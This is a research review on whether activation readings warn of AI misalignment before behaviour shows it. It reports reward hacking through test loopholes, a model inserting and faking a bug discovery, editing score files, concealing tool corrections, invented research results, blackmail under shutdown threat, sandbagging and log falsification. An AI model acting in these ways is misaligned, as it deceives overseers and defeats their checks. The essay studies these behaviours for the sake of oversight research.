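In 2026, Wang and others reported that persona features in a model's activations predict whether a fine-tuned model will show emergent misalignment. Zhang and others found that signals available before fine-tuning predict how well aligned the result will be. Both findings concern the outcome of a training run. To learn whether activations change before behaviour does during the run, researchers have to measure both at many checkpoints.

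### A model that learns to cheat

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) examined whether internal signals change before behaviour does in reward hacking, where a model earns reward through flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. They used reinforcement learning to train models on programming problems, rewarding them for passing an incomplete set of tests with three loopholes. One loophole let a program pass by returning an object that counts as equal to anything a test compares it with. They used a complete set of tests, kept out of training, to check whether the programs worked.

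In the main experiment, on a model with 14 billion parameters, the score on the incomplete tests rose to 0.86, while the score on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. The researchers counted cheating as sustained from step 164, when, for two evaluations in a row, at least a quarter of the model's solutions had passed the incomplete tests but failed almost all the complete ones.

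They tracked three abilities that would help a model cheat. At each checkpoint, they showed the model the same set of solutions, asked it about them, and had two other models grade its answers. They also read its activations just before it answered. Each ability appeared well before sustained cheating:

| Ability | First step in activations | First step in answers | Steps from activations to sustained cheating |
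|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a solution is correct | 22 | 27 | 142 |
| Predicting whether the tests will accept it | 43 | 47 | 121 |
| Explaining how to exploit a loophole | 96 | 103 | 68 |

The internal signal changed first, but developers could have had nearly all of this warning by asking the model questions. The activations changed only 4 to 7 steps before the answers did, and because the two measures use different scales, even that gap may depend on the thresholds chosen. The activation directions also came from step 200, after cheating had become common, so nobody could have used them at step 22.

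A model's answers about known cheating solutions predicted its later cheating better than its current rate of cheating did. Beigi and colleagues scored each checkpoint by how often those answers showed all three abilities. Some models scored high while cheating less than 5% of the time, and twenty steps later they were cheating 37% of the time. Models that scored low but already cheated 15% to 30% of the time were cheating only 25% of the time after the same number of steps.

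This score passed 0.35 around step 124, about 40 steps before sustained cheating. Developers would benefit from this lead only if they checked the score often enough. If they checked every 50 steps, a check would fall within the 40-step lead 80% of the time. They would probably also notice cheating before it reached a quarter of solutions, which would shorten the lead.

A model that already knows how to cheat may give less warning. From step 180, the researchers continued training copies of the model with two of the three loopholes closed. Their answers showed more skill with the remaining loophole only 12 to 17 steps before they began to exploit it more. The researchers rewarded another copy only for programs that passed the complete tests. Cheating fell from 40% to 3%, but the score from the model's answers hardly changed. When they restored the flawed tests, sustained cheating returned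 within 22 steps. An alarm based on the score would have correctly kept sounding while the model behaved well, because the danger remained.

Beigi and colleagues also tested the checkpoints on Betley and others' questions for emergent misalignment, which don't involve programming. The score from the model's answers explained 77% of the variation in how often checkpoints gave misaligned answers, and it rose about 45 steps before misalignment did. This is the closest result to an early warning of a change in values, but the signal came from what the model said when asked, and the researchers didn't report the same comparison for activations. If they counted the 45 steps from step 124, misalignment rose at about the same time as sustained cheating, which developers could have detected with the complete tests.

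Removing the activation directions reduced cheating by 26 percentage points and hardly affected the model's accuracy on ordinary programming. The directions therefore seem to contribute to the cheating, though removing them also made the model fail the flawed tests more often.

*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* reports that signs of cheating often appear in a model's activations early in a single response. This could help developers stop a response before the model finishes it, but the result doesn't show how far ahead they could detect the tendency developing in training.

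### A forecast from training statistics

In *When RLHF Fails*, Abahana (2026) tried to predict reward hacking from measurements taken beforehand. The experiments used small models, about the size of GPT-2, trained to produce responses that a learned reward model scores highly. Abahana compared responses to the same prompt at successive checkpoints and counted a case as reward hacking if the reward model's score rose while a separate AI judge's score fell. A simple statistical model predicted these cases with an AUC of 0.82.

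None of its inputs came from the activations of the model in training. They included the reward, judges' scores, the length, variety and repetitiveness of the responses, and how far the model's output probabilities had moved from their starting point. Abahana estimated another input, the reward model's uncertainty, by randomly switching off parts of the reward model. That input did come from inside a network, but it was the network that grades the responses.

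The judge's previous score had the most weight of any input. A higher score made reward hacking more likely, perhaps partly because a high score can drop by more. Abahana also split the cases at random, so the same prompts and training runs could appear in both the fitting and test data. The AUC may therefore be lower on a new run.

Most of the forecast's alarms were false, even though its AUC was fairly good. Reward hacking made up 6.6% of the test cases. The forecast caught 79% of it, but only 17% of its alarms were correct. Across 576 test cases, that would mean it caught 30 of 38 real cases and raised about 150 false alarms. Abahana recommends using such forecasts to decide what people should examine more closely, not to certify that a model is aligned.

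The study also shows why an internal signal's lead time depends on how carefully researchers measure behaviour. In 3 of 12 training settings, average scores showed no reward hacking between checkpoints, although the responses to some prompts did. An internal signal could therefore appear before reward hacking is visible in the averages but after it is visible in individual responses.

### Signals identified after the event

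Barez and colleagues warn that nearly all the evidence for internal early warnings is retrospective. Researchers study a mechanism after training, define a measure of it, and then apply that measure to earlier checkpoints. The evidence that the local learning coefficient detects stages of training has the same weakness.

Some measures will seem to give a warning by chance. Suppose researchers calculate 200 measures for a finished training run, and each has a 5% chance of jumping, for unrelated reasons, shortly before the change they care about. About ten will look like early warnings. The researchers may have a good explanation for the one they publish, but only new runs can show whether that measure predicts the change.

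A measure can also depend on data from later in the run. In *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, Dhayalkar (2026) tracked which words small text classifiers relied on during five epochs of fine-tuning. The "stabilization point" is the first epoch at which the average change over that epoch and the next is no greater than the whole run's median change, which can't be calculated until the run ends.

The stabilization point was epoch 3 in every run, but the formula gives this result whenever the changes steadily shrink. For example, if the changes in epochs 2 to 5 are 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.06, their median is 0.15, which is also the average of the changes in epochs 3 and 4. The agreement between runs is therefore weak evidence that the classifiers stabilized at epoch 3.

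Researchers have forecast some events, but these forecasts mostly concern abilities or rely on outputs. Barez and colleagues describe a method that uses small models to predict whether an ability will appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing power. A theory that explains grokking as competition between memorized and general solutions correctly predicted that a network could also lose its general solution.

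To estimate which ways of cheating a model would adopt, the research group EleutherAI started the model's reasoning with text that makes cheating likely, then corrected for how rarely the model would write that text itself. The early estimates were far too low, but their trend correctly identified which types would emerge. The group says the method still needs testing in real reinforcement learning. *SimHack* (2026) and *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) also aim to predict reward hacking before reinforcement learning starts.

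A prospective test of an internal alarm would have to do the following:

1. Choose the measure, the alarm threshold and the definition of a change in behaviour using earlier runs, and fix them before the new run starts.
2. Apply them to new runs without using later checkpoints. Some of these runs should lead to a change in values and others should not, and they should include different models and random starting points.
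3. Test behaviour as often as the internals, with the best tests available, and check whether simpler signals, such as the model's answers to questions, give the same warning.
4. Report every alarm and every missed change, along with how much time each correct alarm gave developers to respond.

The runs would have to include many real changes. If there were only two, an alarm that catches half of all changes would have a 25% chance of catching both. Researchers would probably have to cause most of the changes deliberately, for example with flawed rewards, and the alarm might work less well on unplanned changes.

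Barez and colleagues also want developers to decide in advance what they will do when a reading leaves its acceptable range, such as returning to an earlier checkpoint or changing the training data. The developers would then retest the model. No published system does all of this at scale.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose developers divide a training run into 1,000 windows and check for a change in values in each. Two windows contain a real change. The alarm detects 90% of real changes and goes off by mistake in 5% of the other windows. On average, it produces:

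- 2 × 0.90 = 1.8 correct alarms
- 998 × 0.05 = 49.9 false alarms

Only 1.8 of the 51.7 alarms, or about 3.5%, are real. Detecting every change would raise this share only to 3.9%. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.18%. Showing that the rate is that low would take a lot of data, because even 1,500 windows with no real change and no alarm would let developers be only about 95% confident that it was below 0.2%.

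By the same calculation, if Abahana's forecast kept its detection and false-alarm rates but only 2 in 1,000 cases were real, about 0.6% of its alarms would be correct.

Whether this matters depends on how much time or compute an alarm uses up. Barez and colleagues describe a proposal for predicting whether a model will memorize particular texts. A false alarm there wastes only a trial run that takes little compute, so tolerating many of them makes sense. If investigating an alarm about values took a day and developers paused training each time, the 51.7 alarms would delay training by more than seven weeks. Developers would be tempted to raise the threshold or stop investigating.

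A second check could help. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, and developers acted only when both checks raised an alarm, about 39% of these joint alarms would be real. However, developers would miss 19% of real changes instead of 10%. The same event could also easily cause false alarms in both checks. For example, a model that reorganizes internally as it learns algebra may disturb both a probe for deception and a measure of overall complexity without any change in its values.

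### Whether the values have changed

Most of the signals with measured lead times track abilities. In the addition network, the internal change was a better way to add. The first sign in Beigi and colleagues' model was that it got better at judging whether a program was correct, which developers would normally welcome. The researchers note that a model could use all three abilities to write programs that both pass the tests and do the task.

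A model can change what it relies on without changing its values. In one of Dhayalkar's experiments, 80% of the training texts contained a marker that gave away the correct label. The classifiers came to rely on the marker, most heavily around epoch 3, but they stayed fairly accurate on texts without it. The measurements revealed this shortcut, which was hard to see from accuracy alone, but the classifiers' task was the same throughout.

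Persona vectors represent something closer to values, but a malice vector, like a deception probe, might respond to fiction, for instance if fine-tuning had taught the model to write convincing villains.

Sometimes the reasons for an action change while the action stays the same. At step 40, Beigi and colleagues' model used the trick with the object that equals anything and wrote as though this were a proper solution. At step 140, it used the same trick but wrote that this didn't solve the problem and that the tests would accept it. A record of its actions would show the same cheating both times. Its written reasoning suggests that it first used the trick by mistake and later used it deliberately, although it may only have learned what the task required, with no change in how much weight it gave to solving the problem properly.

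An alarm for internal change would also miss drift in which the goal stays the same but its consequences change, as when the coin was moved and the agent kept running to the right.

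## Whether internal inspection finds misalignment that behavioural tests miss

Even a late internal signal is useful if it reveals a problem that behavioural tests never would. To test whether inspection can do this, researchers need models with known faults. In an auditing game, one group trains a hidden objective or habit into a model and others try to discover it.

### Auditing games

In 2025, Marks and others trained a model to believe that the reward models used in training have a fixed set of biases, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate and answers that recommend bottled water. The model learned to satisfy these biases and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated it without knowing its objective. The three teams that had its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages and failed to find it.

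This shows that access to the weights and training data helps, but not how much of the help came from the internals. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, tried to provoke revealing behaviour, and searched the training data. Every team had either both the weights and the data or neither. With only four teams, the one failure could also have had other causes.

*AuditBench* (2026) makes this kind of comparison on a larger scale, with 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were trained not to confess them. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools. It did best with black-box tools, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. The most effective of these had other AI models write varied prompts for the model under investigation. Tools that examine the internals could help, but not as much.

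Some tools that did well on their own failed to improve the agent's results. For example, a tool might list the right clue among a hundred others, and the agent would still have to notice it. The black-box tools may also have done better partly because current AI agents probably have much more practice at writing prompts than at interpreting activations.

Another approach is to make a fine-tuned model report in plain language what it has learned, including its faults. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) do this in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* by adding a small set of trained weights to the model. The method requires only the model and its fine-tuning data. It detected all seven planted behaviours tested, even where narrow training had caused broader misalignment that the data alone didn't predict.

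The closest earlier method missed some of these behaviours and reported wrong ones instead. Kutsyk and Zieliński roughly halved the rate of such false reports but didn't eliminate them, and someone auditing an unfamiliar model couldn't easily tell a false report from a true one. Seven successes out of seven are also compatible with a true detection rate as low as 65%, which would produce seven straight successes about 5% of the time.

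### Reading words the model doesn't say

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a way to translate activations into words. At each position in a text, a language model keeps a running set of numbers, which every layer reads and adds to. After the last layer, the model converts these numbers into a score for each token in its vocabulary. The new method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how the activations in an earlier layer tend to affect those scores, both immediately and later in the text. For each layer, the researchers calculate

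J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is the activation at one position in that layer, and h_final is the activation in the last layer at the same position or a later one. The derivative measures how much each number in h_final changes when a number in h changes slightly. The researchers average this derivative over many positions in 1,000 texts. To read a new activation, they multiply it by J and apply the model's usual last step, which gives a score for every token. The tokens with the highest scores are the reading.

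The averaging matters because an activation can affect a word's score for reasons specific to one text. Suppose a small increase in an activation raises the score of "fake" by 3 in one text and by 1 in another. It also raises the score of "Tuesday" by 4 in the first text and lowers it by 4 in the second. The averages are 2 for "fake" and 0 for "Tuesday", so the lens associates the activation with "fake" only.

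Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) is named after global workspace theory, which holds that the brain makes a small selection of information available to many processes at once, while other processing runs automatically. In the paper's example, people can describe and control their planning of where to go shopping, but they mostly adjust their posture without noticing. The researchers argue that the representations their lens identifies play a role like the workspace's, but they take no position on whether models have experiences.

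In one intervention test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" was prominent in the reading of its internals. When the researchers replaced the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model said it had thought of rugby. Swaps of this kind put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

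The researchers then split the model's representation of each concept into two parts. One part, which a few of the lens's directions could describe, accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variation. Swapping that part succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest. The model's output therefore depends heavily on a small part of its activations, and the lens picks out much of that part.

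The lens can also reveal reasoning that doesn't appear in the output. The researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. The model copied the sentence, and partway through a word the lens showed "nine" in one layer and "seven" in a later one.

### Readings from models with planted faults

Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to the model from the 2025 auditing game. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words at the start of the model's responses, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the objective. An older method, which treats every layer as if it used the last layer's format, found neither word at the same positions in the same model.

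This is impressive because nothing about a multiplication problem would lead a tester to suspect the objective. But the researchers knew which words to count. An auditor who didn't might not have found "reward" and "bias" suspicious in a list that also contained "ai", "chat", "assistant" and "bot".

The other model came from Anthropic's experiment in which cheating on coding tasks led to broader misbehaviour. It first learned about particular ways of cheating from synthetic documents, which researchers write to teach a model something. It then learned to cheat while training in real coding environments. Safety training finally made it behave well in conversation, but it remained misaligned when it worked as a coding agent.

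The researchers gave four checkpoints 40 ordinary coding requests and counted words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" in the readings. They got the strongest results by making each response begin with "I" and reading the activations at that word:

| Checkpoint | Words related to deception |
|---|---|
| Without synthetic documents or reinforcement learning | Essentially none |
| After synthetic documents | Already substantial |
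| After reinforcement learning on code | More |
| After safety training | Fewer, but still present |

The second row could be an early warning or a false alarm, because at that point the model had read about cheating but had not yet practised it. Its readings might show an intention starting to form, or only that the model now associated coding with documents about fraud. The researchers describe the readings as a representation of deceptive intent, but to establish that, they would have to remove these directions and check whether the model cheated less.

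On requests unrelated to code, the lens readings showed no sign of a problem at any checkpoint. Someone who tested the final model only in conversation would have missed the misalignment, with or without the lens. The lens had an advantage on routine coding requests, where the responses showed no sign of the misalignment. But a behavioural test on longer coding tasks could also have found it.

### What developers found in their own models

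Nobody planted the misconduct that Anthropic found when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Gurnee and colleagues describe four cases:

| What the model did | Words in the readings |
|---|---|
| Failed to find a bug, then decided to insert one and present it as a discovery | "panic", "fake" |
| Edited a score file instead of improving the system it measured | "manipulation", "realistic" |
| Replaced a tool's wrong output with the correct value and didn't mention it | "hiding", "secret" |
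| Had another agent approve its action, then treated this as a person's approval | "fake", "fraud", "unsafe" |

In all four cases, the record of the model's actions already showed that something was wrong, and the readings helped explain why. "Realistic", for instance, appeared as the model decided to edit the file, which suggests it was trying to make the false numbers believable and hadn't just misunderstood the task. In the first case, "fake" appeared before the model had written anything that suggested deception.

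The same words can have innocent explanations. "Hiding" appeared before the tool had returned its wrong output, and the researchers attribute it to instructions that described the tool's use as private. In another audit, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for news about interpretability, and the auditor returned invented results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The readings included "fake", "fraud" and "injection", because the model had recognised someone else's deception. An alarm that counted "fake" and "fraud" would have gone off for the model that deceived people and for the one that noticed an attempt to deceive it. (Opus 4.5 then ignored the results and reported research progress it had made up, so its own conduct wasn't blameless.)

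Another experiment comes closer to finding a value that behaviour doesn't show. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes on which reasonable people disagree, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food, and began its answer with the option it liked less. Right after that option, the word "BUT" was much more prominent in the model's internals than when they supplied the option it preferred. Yet the model went on to argue for the supplied option in 88% of cases, and it never argued for the one it preferred. When the researchers supplied a factual error or an obviously wrong choice for a fictional person, the model argued for it only 3% of the time.

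The readings therefore showed a conflict that wasn't visible in the model's answers. However, the researchers already knew which option the model liked less because they had asked it before looking inside. They couldn't have learned what it wanted from the word "BUT".

### Models that recognise a test

Behavioural tests are least informative when a model detects that it is being tested. Gurnee and colleagues studied this with a scenario in which Sonnet 4.5 has access to a company's email and learns that an executive is having an affair and intends to shut the model down that day. Before the model wrote anything, readings of its internals included "leverage", "survival" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional".

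The researchers removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments related to tests, such as "simulation" and "mock", and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each. The model then wrote that the situation was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%. It attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs, or about 7%, compared with none without the intervention. It still usually refused, often on the grounds that blackmail was wrong whatever the consequences for the model.

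An ordinary test would have recorded no blackmail, so this is good evidence that intervening on a model's internals can expose misconduct that behavioural tests miss. Google DeepMind's team drew the same conclusion from Anthropic's earlier tests of the model. The model usually said in its written reasoning that it recognised the test, so anyone who read the reasoning would already have known that. But they couldn't have learned from it what the model would do if it took the threat seriously.

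In the other 29% of the unaltered runs (about 52), the model didn't say that it was in a test, and it never attempted blackmail. If it had believed the scenario in all 52 and attempted blackmail at the 7% rate, we would expect about four attempts, and the chance of none would be about 2%. Perhaps the model often recognised the test without saying so, which is what an inspector would hope to detect. Removing the directions may also have made blackmail more likely in some other way. For example, a model that can't represent "fake" or "simulation" may have trouble doubting anything it reads. The 7% is therefore not an estimate of how often the model would blackmail a real executive.

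### What the readings leave out

The lens has a direction for each token in the model's vocabulary, so a concept that takes several tokens has no direction of its own, although the researchers have begun to extend the method to such concepts. Readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Any small set of the lens's directions accounts for at most 10% of an activation's variation.

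A more serious limitation is that a model can use information that the lens doesn't show. In one experiment, the model read a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. When the researchers asked it to predict that word, it used the grammatical category and chose an adjective, but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the lens's readings. When they instead asked it to name the next word's part of speech, such words appeared at three positions in the same passage.

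A model could come to act on a value automatically. Gurnee and colleagues say that a misaligned behaviour might not pass through the representations their lens reads if the model has practised it enough. A model might deliberate about deceiving a user the first few times and later deceive users automatically. The lens would then show fewer signs of misalignment as the habit became stronger.

Readings can also show concepts that a model isn't pursuing. Telling a model to ignore a concept made it appear more often than giving no instruction about it, and just mentioning a concept could make it appear almost as strongly as asking the model to think about it. An agent told never to falsify records might therefore have "falsify" in its readings because it was following the instruction.

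### Signs that disappear before release

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) warn in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that signs of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues a goal its developers don't want, may appear during training and disappear before release. Inspecting only the final model may therefore be too late. Charnock and colleagues propose giving independent evaluators access to a developer's systems and staff similar to what its own employees have, so that evaluators can examine checkpoints and training data that outsiders normally don't see.

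Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues, without new data, that a scheming model can escape detection at the end of training only if it chooses well when to misbehave and nobody understands its reasoning well enough to guess what it would do in other situations. A model might not meet both conditions halfway through training. Apollo Research is very uncertain but thinks scheming is probably substantially easier to detect during training.

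A related change has been measured in OpenAI's o3 model. While OpenAI was training it to be more capable, the share of responses to alignment tests in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Schoen and others first reported these figures, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) of OpenAI investigated the rise in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. The rise happened before any safety training, and none of the training tasks were alignment tests. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research says in his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that some alignment training at least doubled this kind of awareness.

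Schoen and Nitishinskaya also studied a broader habit they call metagaming: reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor a task when the task doesn't mention this. It became more common in tests of both ability and alignment. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise, because metagaming increased even in a test where the amount of reasoning stayed about the same.

They then compared a late checkpoint from this training with the released model:

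| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released model | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint | Misaligned actions, released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log to avoid a penalty | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Failing on purpose to avoid being withheld from use | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

In another test, which gave the model an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%.

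The first row is the kind of case that worries Apollo Research. The released model hardly ever falsified the log or wrote about being graded. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say it may have learned either to behave well for good reasons or not to write down its reasoning about graders. Someone who tested only the released model wouldn't have known to ask which, and the two researchers were still working on ways to tell.

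All these figures come from what the model wrote, so they don't show whether a sign remained in its activations after disappearing from its written reasoning. Researchers could check by fitting a probe for thoughts about graders at the late checkpoint, realigning it to the released model, and applying it during the log test. A strong response would suggest that the model still had these thoughts without writing them down. A weak response would be harder to interpret, because the model might still have the thoughts but represent them differently.

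Words also changed their meaning during this training. The model increasingly used "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be grading or monitoring it, and the researchers noticed only through extensive manual review. If a model thinks of its overseers as a "scoreboard", the lens may show that word too, and a list of suspicious words compiled earlier in training won't include it.

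### How much written reasoning already reveals

Written reasoning is much easier to read than activations, so inspecting activations is worthwhile only if it improves on reading the reasoning. Charnock and colleagues cite a METR study in which monitors caught an average of 52% of misbehaviour without access to a model's reasoning and 80% with it. If those rates held elsewhere, an internal monitor would be most valuable for catching the 20% that monitors missed even with the reasoning.

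That share could grow. According to the system card for GPT-6 Astra, which Charnock and colleagues cite, Astra is substantially better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without writing out its reasoning, and better at controlling what it writes. When told to, it can deliberately do badly on tests while evading even monitors designed to catch this. Anthropic found that, because of a mistake, 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes had based rewards partly on the model's private reasoning, which could teach a model to write reasoning that looks good.

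Better behavioural tests can also find misalignment that other behavioural tests miss. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude, called Hacker-Opus, to seek reward. Anthropic's automated alignment tests failed to detect severe misalignment, but the model was very willing to join a simulated version of the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents had broken into the company's systems. The simulation revealed the misalignment without any inspection of the model's internals.

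### From planted goals to unplanned ones

The strongest results from internal readings come from models with planted faults, and some ways of planting a fault make it easier to find. *AuditBench* found that models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations of the behaviour, and that better training against confession also made audits harder. Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to two models with planted faults, both trained on synthetic documents. These documents describe the fault in words, and the lens reads words. If a goal developed gradually because certain actions earned reward, the model might never have learned a description of it.

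The coding model provides some evidence about this because reinforcement learning strengthened readings that the documents had produced. But it doesn't show whether reinforcement learning alone would have produced them. To find out, researchers could use only rewards to train a model to cheat, without documents about cheating, and have people who don't know how it was trained examine its readings.

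If the fault wasn't planted deliberately, an inspector also has no otherwise identical model without it for comparison. The inspector could use an earlier checkpoint instead, but ordinary training changes the readings too. Gurnee and colleagues compared a finished model with its base version and found that words such as "sorry" and "grief" had become more prominent in the readings while the model was still reading a message from someone recently bereaved. "Disclaimer" and "fictional" had begun to appear when the model played a character. An inspector looking for drift would have to distinguish a harmful change from many harmless ones like these.

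To narrow the search, Apollo Research suggests that evaluators choose two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently in some worrying respect, and that the developer share only the training data used between them. This would help explain an unplanned change that someone had already noticed. In the Opus 4.6 and o3 cases, people noticed because of what the models did or wrote. The internal readings helped explain the behaviour, but they didn't uncover a misaligned goal beyond what the models' actions and reasoning had already given reason to suspect.

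### From one model to the next

Developers can recalculate the lens for every checkpoint from ordinary unlabelled text, so it should suffer less than a fixed probe when activations change. Gurnee and colleagues did most of their work on Sonnet 4.5 and confirmed the main results on two other Claude models, one smaller and one larger. This is an encouraging sign that the lens will keep working across ordinary steps between models. But its readings are in human words, so if a more capable model developed a concept that people have no word for, the lens could at best return the nearest words.

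More capable models may also gain more control over their readings. When the researchers told models to keep a concept in mind during another task, larger ones generally did so more often. None of them were good at keeping a concept out, so current models apparently can't clear their readings on request. In one set of trials, the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 not to think about things such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and the forbidden concept appeared in its readings nearly every time. "Damn" or a word beginning with "fail" also appeared in most of those trials.

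Training can change the readings much more effectively. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to give principled answers if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. Afterwards, words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its readings even when nobody interrupted, and it behaved better. Removing those representations undid most of the improvement, so in this case they did affect its behaviour. But training a model to describe itself as honest might also fill its readings with reassuring words that have less effect on its behaviour.

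A reading could also become less informative as the model becomes more skilled. When the researchers suppressed the representations the lens reads, models struggled with complex reasoning but could still write fluently and draw many simple inferences. A successor may do automatically what an earlier model had to work out step by step. If "manipulation" appeared in the earlier model's readings but not in the successor's, the successor might have lost the inclination to manipulate people, or it might no longer need to think about how to do it.
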